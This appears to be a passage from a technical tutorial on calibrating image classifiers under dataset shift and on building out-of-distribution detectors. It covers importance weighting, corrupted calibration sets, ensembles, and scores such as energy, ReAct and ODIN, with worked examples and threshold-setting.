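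Suppose the 1,000 calibration inputs with a lead of 4 are scans, 800 from hospital A and 200 from hospital B. The network is right on 92.5% of A's scans and 70% of B's, or 88% overall. Half the scans in use will come from each hospital, so each calibration scan from A gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each one from B gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Weighting lowers the accuracy to 81.25% and raises the fitted temperature from 2.01 to 2.73. Confidence then matches average accuracy in use, although it is still too low for A and too high for B.

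Unequal weights make the fit noisier. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$. It is 640 in this example, so the 1,000 weighted scans are about as informative as 640 unweighted ones.

With images or text, nobody knows the two densities. Engineers usually train a second classifier to tell calibration inputs from unlabelled deployed ones. If $c(x)$ is its probability that $x$ is a deployed input, and $\rho$ is the share of deployed inputs in its training data, then

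$$w(x) = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho} \cdot \frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

With equal numbers of each, a calibration input that the classifier considers 80% likely to be a deployed one gets a weight of 4.

Afrin and Shihab tried this on their judges, using the words in each question, and it changed nothing. Platt scaling had a Brier score of 0.362 with and without weights. The second classifier separated the tasks almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 100%, which means the questions did not overlap. After the usual capping of the largest weights, the rest were nearly equal, and the effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. An effective sample size this high normally indicates a stable fit, but here it showed that the weighting had no effect.

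To rule out a programming error, they built artificial shifts from the judges' records. When both assumptions held and the calibrator was too simple to fit all the data, estimated weights lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, as much as the true weights did. When they reversed the relation between the judge's score and correctness, even the true weights gave no improvement.

Label-shift correction starts from a different assumption, that each class looks the same as before and only the class frequencies have changed. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift*, states it as $p_t(x \mid y) = p_s(x \mid y)$, with the further condition that every label found in use also occurs in the source data. An epidemic is a typical case, because more patients are ill but the illness looks the same on a scan. The weight now depends on the class, and the engineer can apply it directly to calibrated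 probabilities:

$$q_k = \frac{w_k\, p_k}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j}, \qquad w_k = \frac{p_t(k)}{p_s(k)}$$

If 10% of patients were ill in the calibration data and 30% are ill now, the weights are 3 for "ill" and 0.78 for "healthy", and a predicted probability of illness of 40% becomes 72%. When the new frequencies are unknown, they can be estimated from unlabeled deployed inputs. The method corrects the probabilities using a first guess, averages the corrected probabilities over those inputs to get the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing.

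Choi tested weighting in simulations where the assumption holds, on the related problem of building intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Under the strongest shift, intervals built without weights contained it only 83.9% of the time, and weighting raised this to 90%. But Choi gave the method the true size of the shift, which an engineer would have to estimate.

On the judges' real tasks, label-shift correction was the only method that made the average Brier score worse than no correction. It raised the score by 0.023 (95% interval −0.050 to +0.088) and made 49% of cases worse. The method did lower the score, from 0.233 to 0.214, in an artificial test where only the frequency of correct answers changed, but moving from mathematics to summarisation changes much more than that frequency.

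### Corrupting the calibration set

If no deployed inputs are available, an engineer can damage the calibration images on purpose. This assumes that the relation between confidence and accuracy on the damaged images resembles the one that the real shift will produce. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, proposed this procedure:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on the clean calibration set.
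2. Choose ten evenly spaced accuracy levels, from random guessing up to the clean accuracy. For a ten-class network that is right 91% of the time, these are 10%, 19%, 28% and so on up to 91%.
3. For each level, add random noise to every pixel and adjust its strength until the network's accuracy falls to that level.
4. Pool the ten copies of the calibration set with their original labels, and fit the calibrator on the pool.

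They tested the result on other kinds of damage, such as rotation and zoom for CIFAR-10 and blur, fog and snow for ImageNet, averaging the ECE over ten strengths. These are four of their 11 networks:

| Network | No correction | Temperature, clean set | Temperature, corrupted set | Isotonic, clean set | Isotonic, corrupted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 32.3% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 17.6% | 4.9% |
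| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 20.2% | 17.6% | 8.3% | 19.0% | 9.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 13.0% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 5.7% | 4.5% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 2.9% |

Calibrating on the corrupted set improved isotonic regression for all 11 networks and temperature scaling for nine, but it doubled the ECE of temperature scaling for the ImageNet VGG19.

Including corrupted inputs in the calibration set makes the network underconfident on clean ones. Suppose half the calibration set is clean and half is corrupted, every input has a lead of 4, and accuracy is 88% on the clean half and 70% on the corrupted half. The pooled accuracy is 79%, so the fitted temperature is 3.02 and confidence is 79% everywhere. The network is therefore 9 points underconfident on clean inputs and 9 points overconfident on corrupted ones. Calibrating on the clean half alone would have produced no error on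 clean inputs and 18 points of overconfidence on corrupted ones.

Tomani and colleagues found that temperature scaling fitted on the corrupted set had about the same ECE on clean ImageNet images as no correction, so it lost the whole benefit of ordinary calibration. Isotonic regression largely avoided this loss. It can lower small confidences a lot and barely change large ones, which works if the top class tends to have a smaller lead on corrupted images. But it can also change the predicted class, and with a small calibration set it reduced accuracy substantially.

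The method looks better on ECE than on other measures. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, the Brier score was 0.644 with an ordinary temperature and 0.643 with isotonic regression fitted on the corrupted set, while isotonic regression had the worse NLL (2.93 against 2.65). For the CIFAR-10 VGG19, the Brier score did improve, from 0.603 with an ordinary temperature to 0.565 with one fitted on the corrupted set. The tests also favored the method because, much like the calibration pool, they included every strength of corruption up to the point where accuracy was very low. In a system that receives mostly clean images, the method would do harm more often than good.

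Noise also does not represent some shifts well. At the same accuracy, networks are more confident on new subtypes than on corrupted images, so a calibrator fitted on corrupted images would probably leave the networks overconfident on new subtypes.

### Adding unrelated images

An engineer can also add a few images unrelated to the task to the calibration set, instead of damaging the images already in it. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested this by adding photographs of textures. They trained 420 models across eight tasks with real shifts, such as new scanners, new hospitals and wildlife cameras in new places. For single networks, adding the photographs was the most effective way to improve calibration under shift, whichever calibrator they used.

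Calibration sets normally hold only known classes, but this method makes an exception for textures. Textures have no correct label among those classes, so fitting by NLL needs a substitute target for them, such as equal probabilities for all classes. The method assumes that lower confidence on textures carries over to shifted inputs of known classes, but no theory guarantees this.

Roschewitz and colleagues also found that some recent methods designed for shifted inputs did not necessarily do much better than simpler ones. One of these methods already used texture images, so the researchers gave the same images to ordinary calibrators, including temperature scaling, to separate the effect of the method's formula from that of its data. They report that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar inputs, as it did with corrupted sets.

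### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting points. If one network gives "cat" 95% and another gives it 5%, the average is 50%. Averaging lowers confidence where the networks disagree, which tends to happen on inputs unlike the training data. An ensemble can therefore adjust its confidence for each shifted input, whereas temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every input. This depends on the networks making different mistakes. If they all confidently make the same one, the average is just as confident.

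Li and Hoiem compared ensembles of ten ResNet-18s with single networks on shifted inputs: people of ages not seen in training, new breeds of cat and dog, and new species within four broad groups of animals. They fitted every temperature on familiar data only. The table gives the ECE on the shifted inputs.

| Task | Single network | Single, temperature | Ensemble | Ensemble, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
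| Gender from faces | 10.9% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.7% |
| Cat or dog | 7.8% | 6.0% | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| Animal groups | 18.7% | 11.8% | 13.8% | 8.0% |

The combination was best in all three tasks, but it was still less well calibrated on shifted inputs than on familiar ones, where the same ensembles had an ECE between 0.2% and 2.4%. Li and Hoiem also found that the temperatures fitted on familiar data were too low for the shifted data. Raising them would have improved NLL on shifted inputs with little harm to NLL on familiar ones.

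The ensembles in the satellite study worked less well. They removed less than half of the ECE at the middle cloud strength, and for one encoder they raised it by 2.7 points at the highest strength. Lehmann and colleagues trained each ensemble's five linear classifiers on the same frozen encoder, so all five received the same features. If cloud removes information from those features, the classifiers' predictions are unlikely to differ much.

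With an ensemble, the engineer can calibrate each network before averaging their predictions or calibrate the average afterwards. Li and Hoiem found almost no difference. Roschewitz and colleagues, who tested many more models and shifts, found that calibrating first was more effective under shift. This is probably because averaging lowers confidence again after each network has been calibrated, which would help on shifted inputs but cause some underconfidence on familiar ones. Roschewitz and colleagues also advise against combining ensembles with unrelated images, which made the trade-off between familiar and shifted inputs worse.

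### Choosing a calibration set with unlabelled deployment data

The best use of unlabelled deployment data is to label a random sample of it. The sample should include inputs with high confidence, because confident mistakes are the main concern. Sixteen labels were enough to help the judges because their errors were large. In the worked example with a lead of 4, 16 labels would give an approximate 95% range of 1.1 to 8.3 for the temperature, which corresponds to a confidence between 62% and 97%. A network that is only a few percentage points overconfident needs at least several hundred labels.

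If labels are out of reach, the engineer can train a classifier to tell the calibration inputs from the deployed ones and measure its AUROC on held-out examples of both:

- Near 50%, the classifier has found no difference, and an ordinary fit is reasonable. A shift could still be hidden in the labels, for example if doctors have changed how they define a disease.
- At intermediate values, importance weighting is worth trying, provided that the same input would still have the same label. The effective sample size shows how many examples the weighted fit really rests on.
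- Near 100%, the two sets don't overlap on the features used, and weighting cannot work. Coarser features, such as a patient's age and the scanner model, may overlap. Weighting by them assumes that, among inputs with the same age and scanner, logits and labels are related as before and equally common.

Label-shift correction is appropriate when there is a specific reason to think that only the class frequencies have changed, as in the epidemic. A difference in the average prediction is not enough, because many other shifts also cause one.

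Unlabelled inputs from deployment can also help the engineer choose or adapt existing labelled data. If the deployed images are blurry, the engineer can blur the calibration images to the same degree, which relies on a narrower assumption than adding random noise at ten strengths. If the deployed images are scans from a rural clinic, labelled scans from another rural clinic are probably better calibration data than a larger set from the city hospital where the network was trained.

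### Choosing a calibration set with no deployment data

If no deployed inputs are available, the closest substitute is a group of known-class examples left out of training. Li and Hoiem recommend a small validation set sampled differently from the training data. An engineer with scans from six hospitals could train on five and calibrate on the sixth. An engineer classifying species by order could hold back some species from each order. Su and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on new subtypes closed most of the calibration gap on those same subtypes, but that temperature may do less for other new subtypes.

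Training on a variety of subtypes itself reduces overconfidence, so holding back groups gives up some of that benefit. One compromise is to rotate which group is held back. With six hospitals, the engineer trains six networks, each without one hospital, and collects each network's logits for the hospital left out of its training. Fitting a temperature to each set of logits shows how much the best value varies between hospitals. If the temperatures range from 1.5 to 4, no single value will be safe for a seventh hospital. The final network can then train on all six hospitals and use a temperature fitted to the pooled logits, as long as it resembles the six networks in design and training.

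A calibrator with few parameters is usually safer here, because vector scaling and Platt scaling both transferred worse than temperature scaling in most of the comparisons above. If the budget allows several networks, the evidence is strongest for an ensemble of separately calibrated ones. For a single network, the evidence on real shifts is stronger for using unrelated images than for using random noise.

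The balance of clean and shifted examples in a calibration set should match the mix expected in use. In the example with accuracies of 88% and 70%, equal shares left an error of 9 points on both kinds of input. If the engineer expects only one input in ten to be corrupted and weights the clean and corrupted halves 9 to 1, the fitted confidence is 86.2%. The network is then 1.8 points underconfident on clean inputs and 16.2 points overconfident on corrupted ones. A hospital where mistakes on poor scans are especially dangerous may therefore prefer to give those scans more weight than their frequency suggests.

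## Building a novelty detector: score, settings and threshold

Ensembles, importance weights and corrupted calibration sets are all meant to match confidence to accuracy on inputs that have a right answer. Novel inputs have no right answer among the classifier's classes, so the correct confidence in each class is zero. Calibration doesn't ensure this, because it is measured as an average over familiar inputs. A fitted temperature above 1 does lower confidence on novel inputs, but it is chosen only to correct overconfidence on familiar ones.

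Suppose a calibrated classifier has a mean confidence of 90% on familiar inputs and is right on 90% of them. On novel inputs its mean confidence is 70%, and it is always wrong. If 40% of the inputs in use are novel, mean confidence is 82% and accuracy is 54%, a gap of 28 points. If 10% are novel, the gap is 7 points. Neither gap would show up in calibration data that contain only familiar inputs.

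### Calibration methods tested on open-set recognition

Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs from known classes and rejecting all others. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition*, Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) measured how much temperature scaling helps. They trained networks on six randomly chosen classes of a ten-class dataset and tested them on all ten, rejecting an image if its highest probability fell below a threshold. They fitted the temperature on 10% of the training data and averaged the results over five random splits. They also tried OpenMax, an older method that replaces the softmax and estimates the probability of an unknown class. Each cell gives the ECE before and after temperature scaling.

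| Data | Network | All ten classes known | Four classes unknown | Four unknown, OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 6.9% / 1.1% | 34.6% / 23.0% | 33.5% / 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 7.0% / 1.2% | 35.7% / 26.9% | 36.9% / 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | EfficientNet | 3.2% / 1.2% | 37.3% / 27.5% | 33.4% / 15.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet | 0.9% / 0.6% | 22.0% / 20.4% | 22.4% / 21.8% |
| SVHN | DenseNet | 0.8% / 0.6% | 22.9% / 17.8% | 23.1% / 20.9% |
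| SVHN | EfficientNet | 1.0% / 0.4% | 20.7% / 19.7% | 20.9% / 19.3% |

Temperature scaling removed 84% of the first ResNet's calibration error when all classes were known, but only a third of it when four were unknown. OpenMax did not help consistently. The remaining error depends partly on the test's design, since 40% of the CIFAR-10 test images were novel and a smaller share would have lowered the ECE.

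The Brier scores in the same study are harder to interpret. Lyu and colleagues computed the probability of "unknown" by multiplying $1 - p_k$ over the six known classes. This product is at most $(5/6)^6$, or 33%, which it reaches when all six classes are equally likely, so no temperature could have made a network confident that an image was unknown.

More recent work has found the same weakness in stronger networks. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) studied novel inputs that closely resemble a known class, using datasets that include birds and aircraft. Many detectors with a single threshold accepted these inputs with high confidence, and a stronger image encoder sometimes made this worse. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the overconfidence to overlap between the internal features of similar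 known and unknown classes, as in the earlier experiment with cats and dogs.

A better-calibrated method can also be worse at detecting novel inputs. *VOLTA* (2026) compared methods trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 images as the novel inputs. Its own method had an AUROC of 80.2%. Two others reached 84.2% and 86.1% but were considerably worse calibrated, with an ECE above 4%.

### The parts of a detector

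Calibration doesn't solve the problem, so an engineer has to build a separate detector. Many detectors have settings to choose in addition to the score and threshold described earlier.

| Part | What it does | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Turns each input into one number, higher for more novel | The trained network, and for some scores its training inputs |
| Settings | Adjust the score's formula | Familiar inputs, and novel ones or stand-ins for them |
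| Threshold $\lambda$ | Decides which scores count as novel | Held-out familiar inputs only |

Choosing the detector's settings requires novel examples as well as familiar ones, because the settings are meant to separate the two. The threshold can be chosen from familiar data alone, because it fixes how many familiar inputs the detector wrongly flags as novel, which are called false alarms. Novel inputs that the detector accepts as familiar are called misses.

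Researchers often compare detectors by their miss rate when the threshold is set for a 5% false-alarm rate. Many papers call this FPR95 because they count familiar inputs as the positive class.

### Four scores

The **maximum softmax probability** score is the simple one mentioned earlier, one minus the network's confidence, and has no free settings. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) established it as the standard baseline, after finding that novel inputs tend to get lower confidence than correctly classified familiar ones. This tendency is far from reliable because the softmax exaggerates differences between logits, so networks rarely give a novel input equal probabilities for all classes.

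**Energy.** Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses the size of the logits as well as the differences between them:

$$S(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}$$

The energy score's only setting is the temperature $T$. Liu and colleagues leave it at 1, so they call the score parameter-free. For the photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1, the energy is −ln 64.7 = −4.17. An image with logits 1, −1 and −2 would get the same confidence, 84.4%, but a higher energy of −1.17, so it would count as more novel. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network gave a familiar image a confidence of 1.00 and a house-number photograph 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

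For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the energy score lowered the average miss rate over six novel datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%. AUROC rose by only one point on average, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and fell on textures and house numbers. Liu and colleagues argue that training pushes down the energy of familiar inputs. This is only a tendency, because adding a constant to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not the training loss.

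**Activation clipping.** Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, found that novel images often produce a few unusually large values in the network's last layer of features, and that these can cause overconfidence. They cap every feature $h_i$ at a cutoff $c$ before computing the logits:

$$\bar{h}_i = \min(h_i, c), \qquad z = W^\top \bar{h} + b$$

Any score based on logits can then follow, usually energy. The free setting is $c$, which Sun and colleagues express as a percentile of the feature values on familiar data. They tried seven percentiles and chose the 90th using images of random noise as stand-ins for novel inputs. These are the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, averaged over four novel datasets:

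| Percentile | Cutoff $c$ | Miss rate | Accuracy on familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | None | 58.4% | 75.1% |
| 99th | 2.25 | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| 95th | 1.50 | 35.4% | 74.8% |
| 90th | 1.00 | 31.4% | 73.8% |
| 80th | 0.72 | 41.5% | 71.9% |
| 65th | 0.50 | 74.6% | 67.1% |

A cutoff that is too low also removes information about familiar images, and at the 65th percentile clipping did more harm than good. The engineer can avoid the loss of accuracy by using the clipped features for detection and the original ones for classification. On CIFAR-10, clipping helped much less, lowering the miss rate only from 35.6% to 32.9%.

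**Nearest-neighbour distance.** *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) ignores the logits and compares features directly. The method scales the feature vector of every training input to length one and stores it. For a new input with scaled features $z^*$, the score is the distance to the $k$-th closest stored vector:

$$S(x) = \lVert z^* - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

The setting to choose is $k$. The method doesn't require the features to follow any particular distribution, but it takes memory and time. It also fails when novel inputs lie close to familiar ones, as with the dogs whose features overlapped with those of cats.

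### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, improved on the maximum softmax probability by adding a temperature and a small change to the image. They called the method ODIN. Write $p_{\max}(x; T)$ for the highest probability at temperature $T$. For each image, the detector works as follows:

1. Run the network and compute $p_{\max}(x; T)$.
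2. Compute the gradient of its logarithm with respect to every pixel, which shows how a change in that pixel would affect it.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the probability:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\big(-\nabla_x \log p_{\max}(x; T)\big)$$

4. Run the network on the changed image and use $S(x) = 1 - p_{\max}(\tilde{x}; T)$ as the novelty score.

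The third step reverses a well-known attack on neural networks, in which small changes to an image lower the probability of the true class. It raises the top probability of novel images too, but usually by less. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$\log p_{\max}(\tilde{x}; T) \approx \log p_{\max}(x; T) + \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial \log p_{\max}(x; T)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Liang and colleagues found that the sum on the right tends to be larger for familiar images than for novel ones with the same top probability. Suppose two images both have a top probability of 60%, and the sums are 200 for the familiar one and 50 for the novel one. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, their probabilities become about 73% and 63%, so a threshold can separate them. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the approximation becomes inaccurate and detection gets worse.

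Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN's two settings by trying ten temperatures $T$ from 1 to 1,000 and 21 values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.004. For each novel dataset, they chose the combination with the lowest miss rate on 1,000 of its images, then tested on the rest. The tuning and test images therefore showed the same kind of novelty, which makes the results look better than they would on a kind ODIN was not tuned for. The results changed little once the tuning set had more than about 1,000 images.

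The table gives miss rates at 5% false alarms for a DenseNet.

| Trained on | Novel images | Maximum probability | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 82.2% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% |
| 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |

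The fall from 34.7% to 4.3% made ODIN the leading method of its time. The improvement was much smaller when the novel images came from a similar collection, and it almost disappeared in the last two rows. Zhang and colleagues later excluded the shrunk Tiny ImageNet images from their benchmark because shrinking had left obvious artefacts that made the images too easy to detect.

### Why ODIN's temperature is so high

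The calibration temperatures in earlier examples were mostly between 1 and 3. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a study of networks that label each pixel of an image, reports 1.19 and 1.35. For ODIN, by contrast, the best temperature was 1,000 in 55 of the 66 combinations of network, training data and novel data that Liang and colleagues tuned.

The temperature used for calibration has to make the probabilities accurate. A temperature of 1,000 would make them useless, since a ten-class network would then give every input a confidence of about 10%. The detector's temperature only has to produce scores that rank the inputs well, because the threshold can be set to suit whatever values the scores take.

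At a high temperature, the order depends on all the logits equally. Let $z_{\max}$ be the top logit and $\bar{z}$ the mean of all $K$ logits. The top probability is

$$p_{\max}(x; T) = \frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-(z_{\max} - z_j)/T}}$$

For large $T$, each exponential is close to $1 - (z_{\max} - z_j)/T$. The sum in the denominator is then about $K - K(z_{\max} - \bar{z})/T$, which gives

$$p_{\max}(x; T) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{T}\right)$$

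Inputs with the same $K$ and $T$ therefore rank by $z_{\max} - \bar{z}$, the top logit's lead over the mean logit. At $T = 1$, by contrast, the logits closest to the top one matter most, because $e^{-\Delta}$ shrinks quickly as the top logit's lead $\Delta$ over another logit grows.

This is why raising the temperature can reverse the order of two inputs. Suppose a three-class network gives a familiar image the logits 3, 2 and −9, and a novel image the logits 3, 1.2 and 1.2.

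| | Logits | Lead over the mean | $p_{\max}$ at $T = 1$ | at $T = 5$ | at $T = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 3, 2, −9 | 4.33 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.3348 |
| Novel | 3, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.3337 |

At $T = 1$, the novel image looks slightly more familiar than the familiar one, because the familiar image's second class is nearly as likely as its first. At $T = 5$, the familiar image scores clearly higher because its third class is so unlikely. At $T = 1{,}000$, both probabilities are close to one third, but the familiar image's is still higher.

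Liang and colleagues observed this pattern in real images. When a CIFAR-10 network was shown a dog, its logit for "cat" was close to its logit for "dog", but its logit for "truck" was much lower. For an image from Tiny ImageNet, one logit was large and the rest were close together. A high temperature keeps the dog from looking novel because of its resemblance to a cat.

The pattern does not hold for every kind of novelty. When Liang and colleagues trained networks on 80 classes of CIFAR-100 and tested them on the other 20, the best temperature was 1 for all three networks. An image of a red pepper from the unknown classes produced logits much like those for an apple, so the largest logit's lead over the mean could not distinguish the two images.

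Raising the temperature beyond about 100 made little difference, and Liang and colleagues prove that without the pixel change the error approaches a fixed value as $T$ grows. An engineer who leaves out the pixel change can therefore compute $z_{\max} - \bar{z}$ directly, with no setting to tune. This also avoids comparing probabilities that differ only in the fourth decimal place. With two classes, temperature never changes how inputs are ranked, so using this score has no effect on detection.

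*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Wireless Multimodal Foundation Models for 6G ISAC* (2026) also found that high temperatures helped, with detection worst at a temperature of 0.1 and improving as the temperature rose to 100.

A system can use both temperatures, because they apply to the same stored logits. For example, it can compute the detector's score at a temperature of 1,000 and, if it accepts the input, report the class probabilities at 1.7, the calibrating temperature.

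### The scores on a common benchmark

Zhang and colleagues compared these scores on the same networks, using novel classes that did not appear in the test to choose each method's settings. The table gives the AUROC for near and far novel inputs.

| Score | Free settings | CIFAR-10, near / far | ImageNet, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | None | 88.0% / 90.7% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
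| Maximum probability, calibrated | None beyond the fitted $T$ | 88.1% / 91.0% | 77.1% / 87.6% |
| Energy | $T$, usually 1 | 87.6% / 91.2% | 75.9% / 89.5% |
| ODIN | $T$ and $\varepsilon$ | 82.9% / 88.0% | 74.8% / 89.5% |
| Activation clipping | Cutoff $c$ | 87.1% / 90.4% | 77.4% / 93.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | $k$ | 90.6% / 93.0% | 71.1% / 90.2% |

No score was best on every benchmark. Nearest-neighbour distance did best on CIFAR-10 but was the worst of the six scores on near novel inputs for ImageNet, where activation clipping did best. ODIN has two settings tuned on novel examples, but on near novel inputs it did worse than maximum probability, which has no settings, in all four of the study's benchmarks. It did better than maximum probability on far novel inputs in three of them.

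Calibration improved detection on all four benchmarks, by 0.1 to 2.3 points. A calibrating temperature can be enough to reverse the order of some pairs of images. The two images above switch order at a temperature of about 1.15.

ODIN's temperature may matter more than its pixel change. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports an average AUROC on CIFAR-10 of 91.85% for ODIN and 91.84% for the top logit alone. The formula for large $T$ predicts such similar results if the pixel change has little effect and the mean logit is nearly the same for every input.

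An engineer who has little evidence about what novel inputs to expect could reasonably start with the calibrated maximum probability or energy as the score, since neither needs novel examples.

### Setting the threshold with familiar data

Once the score and settings are fixed, an engineer can set the threshold without novel examples. Suppose the engineer will accept a false-alarm rate of 5% and has 1,000 held-out familiar inputs.

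1. Compute the novelty score of each of the 1,000 inputs.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Set $\lambda$ to the 951st smallest score.
4. In use, flag any input whose score is at least $\lambda$.

If there are no ties, the score of a new input from the same distribution is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,001 positions among the sorted scores. The detector flags the input only if its score falls in the top 50 positions, so the chance of a false alarm is 50/1,001, or just under 5%. Using the 950th score as the threshold would raise that chance to 51/1,001, slightly above 5%. For $n$ inputs and a target rate $\alpha$, the threshold should be the score at position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up.

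This guarantee holds for any score, even one that detects novel inputs badly, but it requires familiar inputs that were not used for training or for choosing the settings. Training inputs would be especially misleading for nearest-neighbour distance, because the closest stored vector to each one is its own.

The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of 1,000 inputs that the engineer might have drawn. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out that it doesn't limit the false-alarm rate for the set actually drawn. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) explains that if the threshold is the $K$-th smallest of $N$ scores, the share of familiar inputs below it follows a beta distribution with parameters $K$ and $N + 1 - K$. Here the parameters are 951 and 50, so the false-alarm rate has a standard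 deviation of 0.7 percentage points.

| Familiar inputs | Position of the threshold | False-alarm rate, 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96th | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 951st | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 9,501st | 4.6% to 5.4% |

With 1,000 inputs, the actual false-alarm rate exceeds 5% almost half the time. An engineer who needs more assurance can use a higher-ranked score as the threshold, and *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to search for the right one. Using the 962nd smallest of the 1,000 scores keeps the rate at or below 5% with at least 95% probability. The average rate is then 3.9%, and the detector misses somewhat more novel inputs.

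Some scores also use familiar data in their formulas. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) combines two test statistics after converting each to its rank among familiar inputs. It computes these ranks on one half of the held-out data and sets the threshold on the other, so that no input is used for both.

### False alarms on shifted inputs

The guarantee fails if the familiar inputs in deployment differ from those used to set the threshold. For example, blur may lower a network's confidence in a photograph of a dog enough that the detector flags it as novel. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the familiar test images for ImageNet, the AUROC of the maximum probability on near novel inputs fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. An engineer who expects such images and wants the classifier to handle them should include them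 in realistic proportions in the data used to set the threshold.

### Misses

The false-alarm rate does not measure the share of novel inputs that the detector catches. Bomatter and colleagues note that nobody can control the miss rate without assumptions about how novel inputs differ from familiar ones. For example, a detector that scored inputs at random would meet the 5% false-alarm target exactly but miss 95% of novel inputs.

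The miss rate also varies between kinds of novelty. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, a detector using activation clipping on ImageNet missed 20% of the plant and animal images from iNaturalist and 47% of the texture images. Testing only on iNaturalist would therefore have greatly underestimated the miss rate on textures.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if novel inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of inputs are novel, and the detector catches 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Of 10,000 inputs, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 495, so only 14% of its warnings are right. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% would reduce the wrong warnings to 99, but the detector would also miss more novel inputs, and how many more can't be estimated from familiar data alone.

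## How real novel examples bias a detector

Estimating a detector's miss rate requires novel inputs, but choosing its settings on such inputs biases it toward someone's guess about what novelty looks like. For example, an engineer with a classifier of cats and dogs might collect images of foxes, airplanes and blank images. A search for the best settings will then favour whatever separates those three from cats and dogs. If the engineer leaves out handwritten text, results on the tuning set won't reveal the omission.

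### Expected and unexpected novelties

Suppose a detector uses two features of each input, $x_1$ and $x_2$. On familiar inputs, the features are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. The engineer expects novel inputs to raise $x_1$ by 3 and collects examples that do. Some novel inputs will instead raise $x_2$ by 3, which nobody anticipated.

The best score for separating the expected novelties from familiar inputs is the ratio of their densities:

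$$\frac{p_{\text{expected}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)} = \frac{e^{-(x_1-3)^2/2}\; e^{-x_2^2/2}}{e^{-x_1^2/2}\; e^{-x_2^2/2}} = e^{3x_1 - 4.5}$$

The second feature cancels, so the best detector for the expected kind ignores it. Collecting more examples of that kind won't change this. A false-alarm rate of 5% puts the threshold at $x_1 = 1.645$. The detector then catches an expected novelty when a standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 − 3 = −1.355, which happens 91% of the time. On unexpected novelties, $x_1$ has the same distribution as on familiar inputs, so the detector flags only 5% of them.

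An engineer who doesn't assume a direction for novelty could use the distance from the centre, $\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$, with a threshold of 2.45. This also gives 5% false alarms, and it catches 77% of each kind of novel input. If the engineer had anticipated both kinds, a detector that flags any input with either feature above 1.96 would catch more of them.

| Novel inputs | Tuned on raised $x_1$ | Tuned on raised $x_1$ and raised $x_2$ | Distance from the centre |
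|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ raised by 3 | 91% | 85% | 77% |
| $x_2$ raised by 3 | 5% | 85% | 77% |
| $x_1$ lowered by 3 | Almost none | 2.5% | 77% |

The last row gives results for a kind of novelty missing from both tuning sets. Both tuned detectors flag these inputs less often than they flag familiar inputs.

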